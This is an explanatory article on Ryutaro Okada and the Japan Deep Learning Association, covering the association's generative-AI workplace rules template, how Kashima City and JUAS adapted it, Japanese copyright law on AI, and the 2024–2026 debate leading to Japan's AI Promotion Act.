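# Ryutaro Okada and the Japan Deep Learning Association on generative AI policy

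## Who is Ryutaro Okada, and what is the Japan Deep Learning Association?

Ryutaro Okada (岡田隆太朗) is the executive director of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body that promotes the use of deep learning in Japanese business. Most of today's AI uses deep learning, a technique built on many-layered neural networks. This includes generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to an instruction.

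Okada's views matter for AI policy in Japan mainly because he runs the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA). Many Japanese companies and local governments started from the association's free template when writing rules for their staff on generative AI, and it also sets exams in AI knowledge. Okada had a more direct role in 2024 and 2025, when he sat on the AI System Study Group, the Cabinet Office panel that examined whether Japan needed an AI law.

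### Okada's career

*AI時代に求められる人材育成* (Okada, 2024), a lecture on training people for the age of AI, opens with a short biography of Okada. Born in Tokyo in 1974, he started a company while studying at Keio University, sold it and later founded several more. In 2012 he co-founded ABEJA, an AI company. In 2015 he launched a project that used the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell* to bring academics and companies together. The same year he set up and headed the secretariat of the Infinity Ventures Summit, a community event for people who run IT companies. He set up the JDLA in 2017 as its secretary general, joined its board in 2018 and later became executive director.

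Okada's biography shows that from 2015 on he often brought executives, academics and officials together, which is roughly the job of an industry association. That experience gives him a different kind of authority from a scientist's or a lawyer's. The biography mentions no research or government post.

The JDLA still listed Ryutaro Okada as executive director on its website in August 2026. The same list of directors includes Yosuke Okada, the chief executive of ABEJA, who is a different person.

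### Why the association exists

A group of startups working mainly on deep learning debated for about a year what they should do together before founding the JDLA in June 2017. They announced it that November. Members worked without pay at first, meeting early in the morning or late at night.

These details come from JDLA's *Pitch to the Minister 懇談会 AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について* (2018), a presentation on AI, society and training for Takuya Hirai, then the minister for science and technology policy. The invited speaker on 19 December 2018 was Yutaka Matsuo, not Okada, according to the Cabinet Office's *第21回 Pitch to the Minister 懇談会 “HIRAI Pitch” 議事概要* (2018). Matsuo is an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and chairs the JDLA.

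Matsuo gave the minister two reasons for the association. One was that deep learning was the sort of technology that arrives once in several decades, and that Japan, having lost on the internet, did not want to lose again.

The other reason concerned the market for AI inside Japan. Matsuo called "AI" a suitcase word, one into which people can pack anything, and warned of bad money driving out good. The reasoning is roughly that a buyer who cannot tell a competent deep learning engineer from someone who has relabelled ordinary software will not pay extra for the competent one. Good practitioners then lose work to cheap imitations, and disappointed buyers give up on the technology. A recognised mark of skill would let buyers tell the two apart, which is why the association stresses exams. In a message on its website, Matsuo calls them its "first and most important activity".

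This diagnosis is plausible, but it also suits the JDLA, which charges a fee for the exams that would supply the mark. At the end of the 2018 presentation, the JDLA asked the government to build on those exams when designing support for companies, schools and local authorities. The association has therefore had an interest in the argument from the start, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want evidence from outside the association.

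The worry about losing on technology has persisted. In his 2024 lecture, Okada reproduced an economy ministry slide on Japan's trade deficit in computer services, which the ministry thought could reach about 8 trillion yen a year by 2030. Japan's crude oil imports cost 6.9 trillion yen in 2021. The projection is rough, because the ministry assumed that the deficit would grow as fast as private forecasters expected the domestic cloud market to grow. Still, it illustrates what people in this debate mean by "losing on the internet", which is that Japanese firms pay foreign ones for the software they run on.

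### Members, and whose interests they bring

In December 2018 the JDLA had 19 companies as full members, 12 individual experts and 15 supporting companies. By July 2024, according to Okada's lecture, it had 46 full members, 49 supporting members and 25 public bodies. Two weeks later Okada gave the AI System Study Group almost the same numbers, plus a count of 20 experts. These figures appear in the Cabinet Office's *構成員提出資料* (2024), the papers that the group's members submitted for its first meeting.

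Full members are companies with deep learning at the core of their business, according to JDLA's *Association Member*. Supporting members are companies that agree with the association's aims, in platinum, gold and silver tiers. Public-body members are mostly prefectures and cities, including Shiga, Kochi, Sapporo and Nagoya, plus the education boards of Hiroshima and Yamaguchi. The 2018 presentation had no class for public bodies, so local governments joined as the association grew.

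So the JDLA mainly represents companies that build or sell AI, and secondarily organisations that want to use it. Their interests differ somewhat. For example, a city hall buying a chatbot service may want to discuss liability and data leaks when its supplier would rather not. But nearly all members gain if adoption goes faster and the rules stay workable. Consumers, trade unions, and the writers and artists whose work is used as training data have no membership class of their own.

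The way the association develops policy strengthens this reading. The JDLA (2023) says its study groups exist partly to produce "timely and concrete" policy proposals. The board picks the topics and appoints each chair, normally one of its own directors. The researchers come mainly from the membership, including the staff of member companies, so proposals start with people who have a stake in the industry. The chair may also invite officials from the relevant ministries to observe.

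Of the 13 JDLA directors listed below Matsuo in August 2026, five held posts at companies, including NVIDIA, OpenAI's Japanese arm, ABEJA and the software firm Fujisoft. Five were academics, and the other three were Okada, a lawyer and a former chief executive. It is a little odd for an association founded so that Japan would not lose again to have directors from two of the leading American AI companies. One explanation is that the JDLA has always thought competitiveness depends more on Japanese firms using deep learning well than on their owning every layer of it. The board may also just reflect which companies matter most to the association's members.

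The JDLA's agenda does include some concerns of the industry's critics, though the critics themselves are harder to find among its members. Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo scholar who works on AI and society, chaired the association's public policy committee in 2018 and is still a director. The JDLA told the minister that under Ema the committee ran sessions for members on copyright reform, the European Union's data protection law and debates at the Partnership on AI, an international forum on responsible AI. In *Association activities*, the JDLA also commits to informing lawmakers and officials for the sake of "ethical and healthy development".

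### Matsuo in public, Okada in the office

Matsuo is the JDLA's public face and has chaired it since 2017, according to the University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo*. Okada manages the organisation. The 2018 pitch to the minister fits this division of roles. So does the JDLA's creation in 2026 of its C Certification, which certifies that an organisation has basic AI governance in place. Matsuo explained the scheme to business readers in Nikkei Business' *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*.

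In government, Matsuo has chaired the AI Strategy Council, the state's expert council on AI, since it began in May 2023, and the AI System Study Group since 2024, according to the UN Global Compact's *Yutaka Matsuo*. When Okada joined the study group, its chairman was therefore also the chairman of his own association. Matsuo has also been an outside director of the technology investor SoftBank Group since 2019.

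The overlap goes further than these two men. Three of the AI Strategy Council's eight original members appear on the JDLA's own lists: Matsuo, Ema and Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony's computer science laboratories and a JDLA expert member. Fumiko Kudo, an expert member in 2018, sat with Okada on the study group in 2024. Fairly few people in Japan know both AI and policy, so some overlap would be hard to avoid. The overlap proves that the JDLA had access, but it doesn't show whether that access changed any decision.

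Ryutaro Okada, who belonged to the study group, is a different person from Atsushi Okada (岡田淳), the AI Strategy Council member. Atsushi Okada is a lawyer at the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto and appears in the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

It can also be hard to tell Okada's opinions from Matsuo's. Many of the slides on national strategy in Okada's 2024 lecture are credited to Matsuo's laboratory or the economy ministry. In one slide, the laboratory judged that Japan had started from a difficult position but had kept making the best possible moves for a year, with examples including new public money for computing power, a national AI safety institute and the AI Strategy Council's discussions. The laboratory was praising a policy that Matsuo had helped to steer, and Okada was the manager of Matsuo's association. Okada presumably agreed with the slide, since he chose to show it,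 but it is weak evidence that he reached this view independently.

Much of the policy debate around both men concerns how binding AI rules should be. In Japan Spotlight's *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024), a round table with Matsuo and two officials, the moderator Masakazu Toyoda compared AI to the car, which made travel far easier but also killed people. He asked what sort of regulation would suit AI. The usual answers are soft law, which steers behaviour through guidelines and standards without legal penalties, and hard law, which consists of enforceable statutes and regulations. The AI Guidelines for Business that two Japanese ministries issued in April 2024 are an example of soft law, while the European Union's data protection law, with its heavy fines, is hard law.

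The JDLA was working with soft law well before generative AI. By late 2018 it had made proposals to the economy ministry during the drafting of guidelines on AI and data contracts. It had then begun looking at how to turn the guidelines into a model contract short and plain enough for a young startup founder to use. Condensing official guidance into a form people can fill in is a modest kind of influence, but the form may reach more companies than the guidance does.

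### The first response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to Okada's lecture. The JDLA responded with what it called an emergency event on the evening of 9 March 2023. The two-hour event was titled "The impact of generative AI", with a subtitle about how ChatGPT would change the world. The association posted the recording publicly on YouTube.

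The JDLA's two-hour talk is of interest mostly for its date, a little over three months after ChatGPT came out. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI produced its draft white paper in April, quoting both Matsuo and Kitano on how large the change would be. The association had started explaining generative AI to the public before the government's main advisory body, the AI Strategy Council, first met on 11 May.

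Its members also had commercial reasons to move quickly. ABEJA, the company Okada had co-founded, released its own large language model commercially on 16 March, one week after the event. The timing shows how close the JDLA was to the business it was explaining, although nothing suggests that the launch and the event were connected.

On 26 May the AI Strategy Council set out its first provisional view of the issues. It listed risks including leaks of confidential information, misuse of personal data and copyright infringement. Its starting point was that AI developers, providers and users should assess the risks themselves, with government and others adding a framework where necessary. For an ordinary company whose staff were already pasting documents into ChatGPT, that meant writing its own rules.

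## What does the association's template for rules on using generative AI say?

On 1 May 2023, the JDLA had already published model rules for organisations in that position. The template is titled *生成AIの利用ガイドライン* (guidelines for using generative AI). In notices copied on the bookmarking site はてなブックマーク, the JDLA invited anyone to download it for free and to add or change clauses to suit their purposes. Version 1.1 followed in October 2023.

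The JDLA wanted the template to speed up adoption of generative AI. It aimed to help organisations considering the technology introduce it smoothly, and to help spread it through industry and society. The user association JUAS quotes these aims in *生成AIガイドラインに新解釈を加える* (2025), its own reworking of the template. Rules can help adoption because a company without them may forbid chatbots altogether or leave staff to use them without its knowledge, and neither does much to spread the technology.

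Matsuo signed the foreword, in which he noted that many individuals already used tools like ChatGPT and that organisations had begun trials, hoping to raise productivity. Okada linked to the template in the slides for his July 2024 lecture. The document is therefore better evidence of the association's position than of Okada's.

### The clauses in use

Since the JDLA meant organisations to edit the template, its approach is easiest to see in rules that staff have to follow. One example is *生成AIの利用ガイドライン（第１版）* (2023), which Kashima City in Ibaraki Prefecture adopted that December. It has the same title as the template, and its explanatory notes discuss what an organisation might want to ban, which suits a model text better than a finished city rulebook. Kashima doesn't credit the JDLA, so its wording can't be attributed to the association. But JUAS, which names the template as its base, lists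 nine risks, all of which also appear in Kashima's rules. Those rules are therefore a reasonable guide to the template's general approach, though not to its exact text.

Kashima's rules begin with a list of permitted services. Staff may use ChatGPT and Masaru-kun, a chatbot that a group of local authorities and companies provides to its members. They must discuss any other service with the city's digital office before using it. Legal risk depends on how a service handles data, so a general permission to use "generative AI" would mean little. Staff must also get approval for their purpose beforehand. The city wants to avoid "shadow AI", meaning tools staff use without the organisation's knowledge.

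Kashima then bans three uses outright:

- entering information from two of the city's security classes
- pasting AI output unchanged as the whole of a document for outsiders
- using ChatGPT for work with its training function switched on

The remaining clauses are based on a simple model of these services, in which a user enters data and the service processes it and returns a result. Kashima therefore has separate rules for inputs and outputs. JUAS is noticeably more permissive on inputs, as the table below shows.

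| What the user types in | Kashima | JUAS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's copyrighted text | Allowed, but check the output | Allowed unless the aim is a near copy |
| Registered logos and designs | Allowed, but check the output | Allowed for analysis, not for imitation |
| A celebrity's name or face | Allowed, but no commercial use of the resulting likeness | Allowed for internal analysis; commercial use needs permission |
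| Personal data | Banned | Allowed in an in-house tool, for the purpose of collection |
| Secrets received under a confidentiality agreement | Banned | Allowed for translating or rewording to help one's own work |
| The organisation's own secrets | Banned | Allowed in an approved tool |

The two agree on the top half of the table because typing in a logo or a famous name harms nobody by itself. The harm comes from publishing something that resembles it. They differ on personal data and secrets, where entering the information may itself cause harm.

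Kashima's reasons for its bans are practical. ChatGPT's default settings at the time let OpenAI train its models on what users typed. A city could ask every resident for consent, but Kashima thought this unrealistic. Switching training off didn't solve the problem, since an outside server would still keep the data for a while. Kashima notes that an organisation breaks no law by entering its own secrets, but the information could lose its legal protection as a secret, or the organisation could lose the ability to patent an invention.

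On outputs, Kashima tells staff to do the following:

- Check facts independently. A language model builds plausible sentences by choosing likely next words, so its answers may be false.
- Look for existing works, trademarks and designs that resemble the output before publishing it.
- Rewrite the output where ownership matters. Copyright may not arise in text that a machine produced without a person's creative contribution.
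- Read the provider's terms. Free users of the image generator Midjourney, for example, could not use their images commercially.
- Have several people check outgoing text for discriminatory or unethical content.
- Keep a record of the output and label it as AI-generated.

This is sensible advice, though it adds up to a lot of work for someone who wanted to save ten minutes on a letter.

### A client's confidential contract

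Under rules like Kashima's, an employee who wants a chatbot to summarise a client's confidential contract first checks whether the service is on the list and whether a manager has approved the purpose. Kashima applies the same rules to staff who use their own accounts for work.

The contract probably names the people who signed it or manage the account. Kashima bans all personal data, so the employee would at least have to remove the names. Copyright is less of a worry, since summarising a text for internal use is unlikely to produce something that competes with it.

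Under the confidentiality clause, an employee who types a client's secrets into an outside service discloses them to the provider, a third party, and may therefore break the agreement with the client. The city of Kashima says in its notes that there would be no breach if the provider had no access to the text, or only limited access for monitoring, and the employee used the information for the agreed purpose. A breach is likely if the provider trains its model on the text. Kashima still bans entering such secrets in every case, partly because a provider may change its settings in a later version.

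JUAS would probably let the employee continue. It treats translating a client's document, or rewording it to aid understanding, as compatible with a duty of confidentiality, but says that using the document for research, development or AI training may break that duty. JUAS takes this distinction from an economy ministry extract on secret information and generative AI (2024). A summary is clearly among the permitted uses, but a strictly worded agreement could still forbid sharing the document with any outside supplier.

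So the employee needs to read two contracts, the client's confidentiality agreement and the company's agreement with the AI provider. The economy ministry's checklist for the second, *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025), distinguishes services that use a customer's inputs to train general-purpose AI, services that train on them only as far as serving that customer requires, and services that don't train on them at all. It also covers sending personal data abroad, storing logs and changes to the provider's terms. Kashima was worried about those changes. An audit right or a promise of notice doesn't remove the risk, but it is a better option for a company than a blanket ban.

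If the employee does get a summary, somebody still has to compare it with the contract, because a chatbot could leave out an exception to a termination clause and still produce a summary that reads well. Kashima also points to an OpenAI policy of the time against tailored legal advice that no qualified person had reviewed. Telling the client what rights it has under a contract is different from summarising it.

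JUAS's later guidance on using generative AI, *生成AI活用ガイドライン* (2026), includes contract review among its use cases. The AI picks out important clauses, compares them with a standard form and drafts amendments. Staff must use an approved tool and check the result themselves. The guidance isn't entirely consistent, though. On a page of basic precautions near the front, JUAS tells readers never to enter customers' personal information or details of confidential projects, so an employee who read only that page would not use AI to review a contract. In later cases, staff enter roughly this kind of information into approved systems.

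### Copyright in training, input and output

Copyright raises different issues when a developer trains a model on a work, when a user enters a work into the model, and when someone publishes the output. The central provision for the first two is Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which took its present form in a 2018 reform. It permits people to use a work, as far as necessary, when their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. Information analysis is one of the Act's examples. The permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

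A developer can therefore usually copy novels to train a model without asking the novelists, because extracting statistical patterns is different from reading for pleasure. Kashima applies the same reasoning to users, calling the copyright risk of typing in someone else's work "quite low". Kashima says much the same about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data.

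Kashima describes one limit that matters to companies building their own chatbots. An organisation may store other people's works on a server for the AI to draw on. But if staff can also open and read them, as many companies would like, the organisation has gone beyond what the analysis requires, and Kashima thinks Article 30-4 no longer protects it.

Article 30-4 gives no general permission to publish an output that resembles an existing work. Kashima found no clear standard in 2023 for when such an output infringes copyright, so as a precaution it bars staff from putting an author's name or a work's title in a prompt and from using a model trained only on one creator's works.

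The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright policy, gave more detailed guidance in March 2024 in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (on the approach to AI and copyright). The guidance does not bind courts. It supports the basic division between training, input and output, but it is stricter than Kashima in two places. Article 30-4 doesn't apply to a developer who fine-tunes a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works, because that developer also has a purpose of enjoyment. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to a user who types in a work to get something similar back. On outputs, the agency kept the usual test for infringement, under which the new work must be similar to the old one and rely on it. If the old work was in the training data, a court would normally presume reliance, even if the user had never heard of the work.

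The October 2023 version of the template predates this guidance. JUAS adopted the stricter position on inputs in 2025, citing an earlier seminar by the agency. In its example, an employee may ask a chatbot to summarise a competitor's advertisement and analyse the marketing strategy behind it, but may not ask for similar new copy. This example is easier to remember than a clause about non-enjoyment purposes, and it warns users before they type.

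Many creators object that developers may train on their work without consent or payment, which a workplace template can't fix. Defenders of Article 30-4 reply that copyright protects expression rather than ideas or style, that copies remain unlawful at the output stage, and that the exception for unreasonable harm still applies. This reply is legally sound as far as it goes, but it offers little to an illustrator who loses commissions to images that resemble their style without copying any one picture.

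Both sides responded to the government's consultation on its draft AI Guidelines for Business in early 2024. According to the two responsible ministries' summary (2024), 47 organisations and companies sent 441 comments, and individuals sent 3,506. The organisations included the JDLA and groups representing visual artists, record companies and anime workers.

The government has since turned to transparency. Masayuki Watanabe, a lawyer at the firm Miyake, describes a draft Cabinet Office code in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, seminar slides from August 2026. Covered businesses would publish an outline of their practices and answer enquiries from rights holders and users, or explain why they don't. The code carries no penalties, but the Cabinet Office would publish a list of companies that accept it.

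The draft code does not cover companies that only use AI internally, but it may cover a company that sells an industry-specific service built on someone else's general model. The code would therefore matter more to the JDLA's full members, which build and sell AI, than to most organisations that copy the association's template.

### Who uses the template, and what they changed

JUAS reported in 2025 that many companies were using the JDLA template as a reference for their own rules. It also named Chiba Prefecture and Sophia University as bodies whose guidelines cite the template, which shows that it reached beyond the association's industry members. JUAS gave no count of adopters, and a citation is weak evidence that staff read or follow the resulting rules.

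The JUAS group that reworked the template called itself the "brake team". It nevertheless thought the template braked too hard, and listed six problems:

- It contained nothing but prohibitions.
- Legal quotations and technical terms made it hard to read.
- Its account of risk dwelt too much on copyright.
- It didn't explain what generative AI was.
- It had no pictures to hold a reader's interest.
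- It gave no use cases, so readers couldn't imagine using the technology in their own work.

The complaint about prohibitions is the most serious, since the JDLA published the template to encourage use. The problem may be partly that the template had two audiences. A legal department wants to know why an input is risky and which statute applies, while someone in sales wants to know whether they can submit it. JUAS wrote for the person in sales, cutting the legal language and giving examples of a "good" and a "bad" request for many of the risks.

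A year later, JUAS issued new guidance that moved further from the original. It reported a communications ministry survey in which 46.8% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, compared with 84.7% in the United States and 84.4% in China. The guidance was meant to turn non-users into regular users. JUAS said it was based on about 20 use cases, although the index lists 16, from call centres to sustainability reports. Each case sets out a task, the data and technology involved, and the likely risks.

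The survey suggests that free model rules, available for nearly three years by then, were not enough for Japan to catch up. It doesn't show that the template failed, because Japanese companies may lag for reasons unrelated to internal rules, such as old IT systems or a shortage of staff who know how to use the tools, and nobody knows what the figure would have been without the template. JUAS responded by giving people examples of what to do with the technology, which seems right to me only if employers also provide a tool in which those uses are allowed.

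### The government's own templates

Public bodies now have official templates too, including the Digital Agency's *〇〇省 生成AIシステム利活用ルール（ひな形 Ver1.0）* (2025), written for ministries. It has separate rules for before and during use. Before using a system, officials must understand the risks of leaks and false output, as well as the information the system's operator has given them about permitted uses, accuracy, security and whom to contact when something goes wrong. The template also refers officials to a separate warning about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, and similar products.

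The communications ministry (総務省) template for local authorities, *（自治体名）生成AIシステム利用ガイドライン（ひな形Ver1.0）*, relies more on administrative rules than on legal explanation. Staff may use only the systems designated by the authority's IT policy department, unless the department approves a request to use another. A table sets out who may use each system, for which work and with what class of information.

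That table deals with the disagreement between Kashima and JUAS. An authority could bar confidential material from a public chatbot but allow it in a secure system, and employees would only have to look up what is allowed. The IT department has to assess each system and keep the table current. A small town may find a flat ban easier, even if it benefits less from the technology.

The JDLA cannot require anyone to use its template, but ministries have to follow the central government's guideline on buying and using generative AI, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026). The guideline first appeared in May 2025, and the government revised it in June 2026, widening the range of generative AI it covers.

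### Do the 2023 rules cover AI agents?

AI agents can carry out a series of steps for their users, such as searching files, filling in forms and sending messages. The lawyer Izumi Hayashi noted in an article on generative AI and trade secrets (2025) that more companies were adopting them by late 2025. Rules from 2023 only partly cover these agents.

Kashima's safeguards depend on a person deciding what data to enter and checking the result before using it. But an agent with access to a company's files may choose its own inputs, and if it also has access to email, it may send the answer before anyone has read it. In the contract example, the agent could find the confidential document in a shared folder while working on another request and pass it to an outside service, even if the employee never pasted it anywhere.

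The bans on particular kinds of data still make sense, but someone has to turn them into limits on what the agent can open. The duty to check outputs has to become a point where the agent stops and waits for approval. A company would also need a log of the agent's actions, because a saved copy of the final text wouldn't show which files the agent had read.

JUAS called 2025 the "first year of AI agents" and includes agents in two of its 2026 cases, on marketing and supply chains. There it mostly repeats the familiar advice to use approved tools and have a person check the result. Its most useful rule for agents, from a case on finance work, requires human approval before the system sends an important message or finalises a transaction.

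## What has Okada argued about regulating AI, and what did Japan decide?

In mid-2024 Japan had AI guidelines but no AI law, and the government asked the AI System Study Group whether that should change. Okada was one of 14 members at the group's first meeting on 2 August. His written submission contains no argument about regulation.

It consists of two slides, which the Cabinet Office published with the other members' papers. The first introduces the JDLA, and the second maps its activities, including training, business contests and study groups that work on standards. The stated goal is a society in which people take up AI on their own initiative. The slides are compatible with support for strict regulation, although the wording of that goal could be read as a preference for voluntary rules.

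The next slide in the file does concern policy, but it is by Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, not Okada. The file's bookmarks list it under Hirano's name, and he cited it as his own in a later paper. The slide paraphrases a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people should be able to know that they are dealing with an AI system and to contest its results. Hirano later criticised reliance on ethics and guidelines, so crediting the slide to Okada would attribute to him a position that much of his industry opposed.

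The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) summarises each member's remarks without naming the speaker. Readers can sometimes work out who was speaking from the documents members submitted. For example, one member raised three points, on basic principles, compatibility with foreign rules and how detailed a law should be, and Fumiko Kudo had submitted a memo with the same three points. Nothing in Okada's slides can be matched to a remark in this way, so the minutes don't show his views on how strict an AI law should be, or on severe or long-term risks from AI.

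The JDLA's study group on AI governance, which ran from 2020 to 2023, proposed sharing oversight of AI among many actors. This fits well with soft law, but it leaves open when the state should be able to compel a company to act, which was the main question in 2024.

### The group's instructions

Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, told the August meeting that Western countries were combining hard law with soft law. She said Japan had relied on guidelines it could revise quickly, and now had to consider whether it also needed legislation. She added that in several surveys, many people in Japan and abroad had wanted some regulation of AI.

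Prime Minister Fumio Kishida closed the meeting with four principles:

1. Japan should reduce risks and promote innovation together, building on guidelines and adding measures according to the size of the risk.
2. The system should be flexible enough to keep up with technology and business.
3. It should work alongside other countries' rules and follow international guidelines.
4. The government should buy and use AI properly itself.

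The first principle matters most because Kishida made guidelines the base before the group had held any hearings. Members who wanted binding rules therefore had to show why guidelines were not enough.

The membership also leaned towards business. Five of the 14 members came from companies or business associations: Okada, one employee each from Fujitsu, NTT and NEC, and a representative of the software industry. The NEC employee also represented Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Consumers had one representative, Yuka Kakinuma of a national association of consumer advisers. The others were mostly academics and lawyers.

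### The case for existing law and guidelines

Two AI companies gave the fullest defence of soft law at a hearing on 10 September, which the Cabinet Office summarised in *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). One was ABEJA, which Okada had co-founded. He attended as a member of the study group, but ABEJA's lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, spoke for the company.

Furukawa argued that nobody can assess an AI system's risk apart from its use. The same language model might be used to draft a party invitation or advise a patient, and a mistake matters far more in the second case. Furukawa therefore wanted regulators who already understand fields such as medicine or transport to handle AI in those fields, with guidelines to fill the gaps. In Furukawa's view, people thought Japan had no rules on AI mainly because officials hadn't explained how existing laws applied to it.

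He also opposed special rules for large generative models, since experts had not agreed on what such rules should require. For example, developers might have to publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But Furukawa said nobody could compare the results without a shared method and test data.

Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, argued that the market would weed out unethical AI, because developers worry about their reputations and corporate customers don't want to buy a service that might embarrass them. It said the state should legislate only where the market failed to do this. The company also opposed rules based on a model's size, because the quality of training data increasingly mattered more than size. It doubted that foreign developers would hand security-sensitive information to Japan even if a law required it, and said startups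 would struggle with the cost of heavy reporting duties.

When a member asked which problems existing laws failed to cover, Preferred Networks could not give an example. This helps its case if the laws do cover everything, but a developer may not be the first to hear about harm to someone else's customers.

Keidanren's members took a similar but slightly softer view. Miho Naganuma of NEC reported on a short survey of them in the Cabinet Office's *AI制度研究会 構成員提出資料* (2024), the papers for the group's December meeting. They wanted to rely mainly on existing law and soft law, with hard law only for risks that current statutes could not cover. Almost all the responses came from developers, providers or users of AI, so the survey shows what businesses would accept but gives little evidence of what their customers or job applicants wanted.

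### The case for binding rules

In August, one member gave an example of the weakness of soft law. When the member explained the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies and mentioned that they carried no penalty, the companies turned to another topic. The member still thought that major firms followed soft law and that Japan should limit hard law for now. But the member thought Japan might need the power to make companies disclose information, and that companies that tried to follow the guidelines deserved some benefit, such as certification.

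At the September hearing, a member accepted that reputation mattered but said important areas sometimes need hard law and enforcement of existing statutes. Neither speaker is named in the minutes.

Hirano gave the most detailed criticism in his December memorandum. Much of it concerned software that companies use to assess job applicants, including tools that supposedly read emotions from a person's face. He cited research that found little scientific basis for these tools. An applicant who loses a job because of one isn't a customer of the employer that bought it or the vendor that supplied it. This is a good answer to Preferred Networks, because a company's wish to please its customers does little for other people.

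Voluntary audits have a similar problem, because an auditor paid by the developer has a reason not to find much wrong. Hirano warned that this could lead to "audit laundering", in which a bad system gets a clean certificate. He wanted independent audits that the public could see. He also suggested that applicants might need a right to opt out of AI assessment, and one to an explanation so that they could contest the result.

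Hirano also wrote more directly about severe risk than any other member. He asked Japan to prepare for "black swans", rare and damaging events that few people expect. He cited the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as past examples. He included artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most things a person can, among future ones, and noted that people had once mocked it as science fiction. He thought the government should at least track how fast AI was advancing, and that Japan might eventually need controls on AI similar to those it has on nuclear material.

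Most of Hirano's evidence was American, as he acknowledged. He thought Japan should learn from American cases where it had none of its own. His one well-known Japanese example was the recruitment site Rikunabi, which predicted which students would turn down job offers. His argument therefore relies more on reasons to expect harm than on a record of harm in Japan. That is a limitation, but a government that waited for a long record would have to let the harm happen first.

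Okada first asked ministries to check whether companies using AI were obeying existing law, for example on sex discrimination in hiring, and to enforce it. He did not ask for a law on everything. He also pointed out that soft law can gain legal force, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent may treat an official guideline as the standard of care. A regulator can also supervise self-regulation and threaten to legislate if it fails.

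This makes the choice between soft law and hard law look less stark. The lawyer Atsushi Okada, the AI Strategy Council member, made a related point in September 2025, according to Cabinet Office minutes. He said that law usually follows new technology, and that this isn't necessarily bad. He said the important thing is to separate the areas that suit legislation from those that don't, and to combine law with technical measures and contracts.

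The two sides disagreed most about the source of the danger. If it depends almost entirely on how people use AI, Furukawa was right that a hospital regulator should deal with hospital AI. But if a model can help many people carry out cyberattacks, no single industry's regulator is responsible for it, and the developer is the obvious one to regulate first.

### From the interim report to the AI Promotion Act

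The group presented a draft report on 26 December 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the draft left products such as medical devices and self-driving cars to existing safety law. For AI more generally, the state would issue guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023. It would also investigate malicious cases and find out what the main AI companies were doing about safety. Matsuo, who chaired the meeting, thought the plan had gone beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill.

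The public then sent 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals wrote more than 4,000 of them, and roughly three quarters of those were about worries such as false information and regulation. Thirty-eight organisations sent about 340, many of them asking the government not to go too far with investigations or certification. The government added some details, including examples of rules that require labels on AI-generated content and a line on the importance of retraining and AI literacy. It said the substance had not changed, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

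Okada and Hirano both attended in December and again on 4 February 2025, when the group approved the final interim report. Both times Matsuo asked for objections and nobody raised one. The closest the minutes come to recording Okada's position on regulation is that he didn't object to a plan for light legislation on top of guidelines. This doesn't show that he preferred the plan to a stricter or looser one.

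Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office gives two reasons for it, that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people worried about the risks. The news site 日本時事新聞 sums up its main provisions in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026):

- The prime minister heads an AI Strategy Headquarters of all cabinet ministers, which draws up a national plan for AI.
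- Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government policy.
- Article 16 has the state gather information on AI and analyse cases in which improper use has violated people's rights. The state can then offer guidance and advice.
- A supplementary clause requires the government to review the Act and change it if necessary.

Neither article carries a penalty. If a company's AI unfairly rejected a large number of job applicants, officials could investigate under the Act and advise the company to change the system, but could not fine it for ignoring the advice. The applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination. So although the AI Promotion Act is a statute, it works mostly like soft law, which is what the business members had asked for.

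The government filled in the details with a guideline under the Act in December 2025 and a new edition of the AI Guidelines for Business in March 2026. The cabinet adopted the first national plan on 23 December 2025. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, had promised to review it at least once a year for the time being. In the July 2026 version of the plan, the government also committed to constant review.

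A new expert panel took over from the study group in September 2025. Ryutaro Okada is not on the attendance lists for its meetings that month and in April 2026, though two other people with his surname are, Atsushi Okada and ABEJA's Yosuke Okada. Only six of the study group's 14 members appear on the September list, so his absence is not a sign that the government had fallen out with him. Hirano and Kakinuma, the consumer representative, are missing too. The JDLA was still well represented, since Matsuo chaired the panel and three other people with JDLA posts or expert membership sat on it.

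### Japan turns towards penalties

By April 2026, some members of the new panel wanted more from the law. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University who had served with Ryutaro Okada, noted that companies gave information under Article 16 voluntarily and said the Act needed continual improvement, according to the Cabinet Office. Atsushi Okada wanted the government to make full use of the existing Act first. Yosuke Okada raised the possibility of requiring safety systems in which AI, instead of people, keeps other AI safe. This went further than what his company's lawyer had told the study group in 2024. Yosuke Okada is a JDLA director, but his opinion is not the association's policy.

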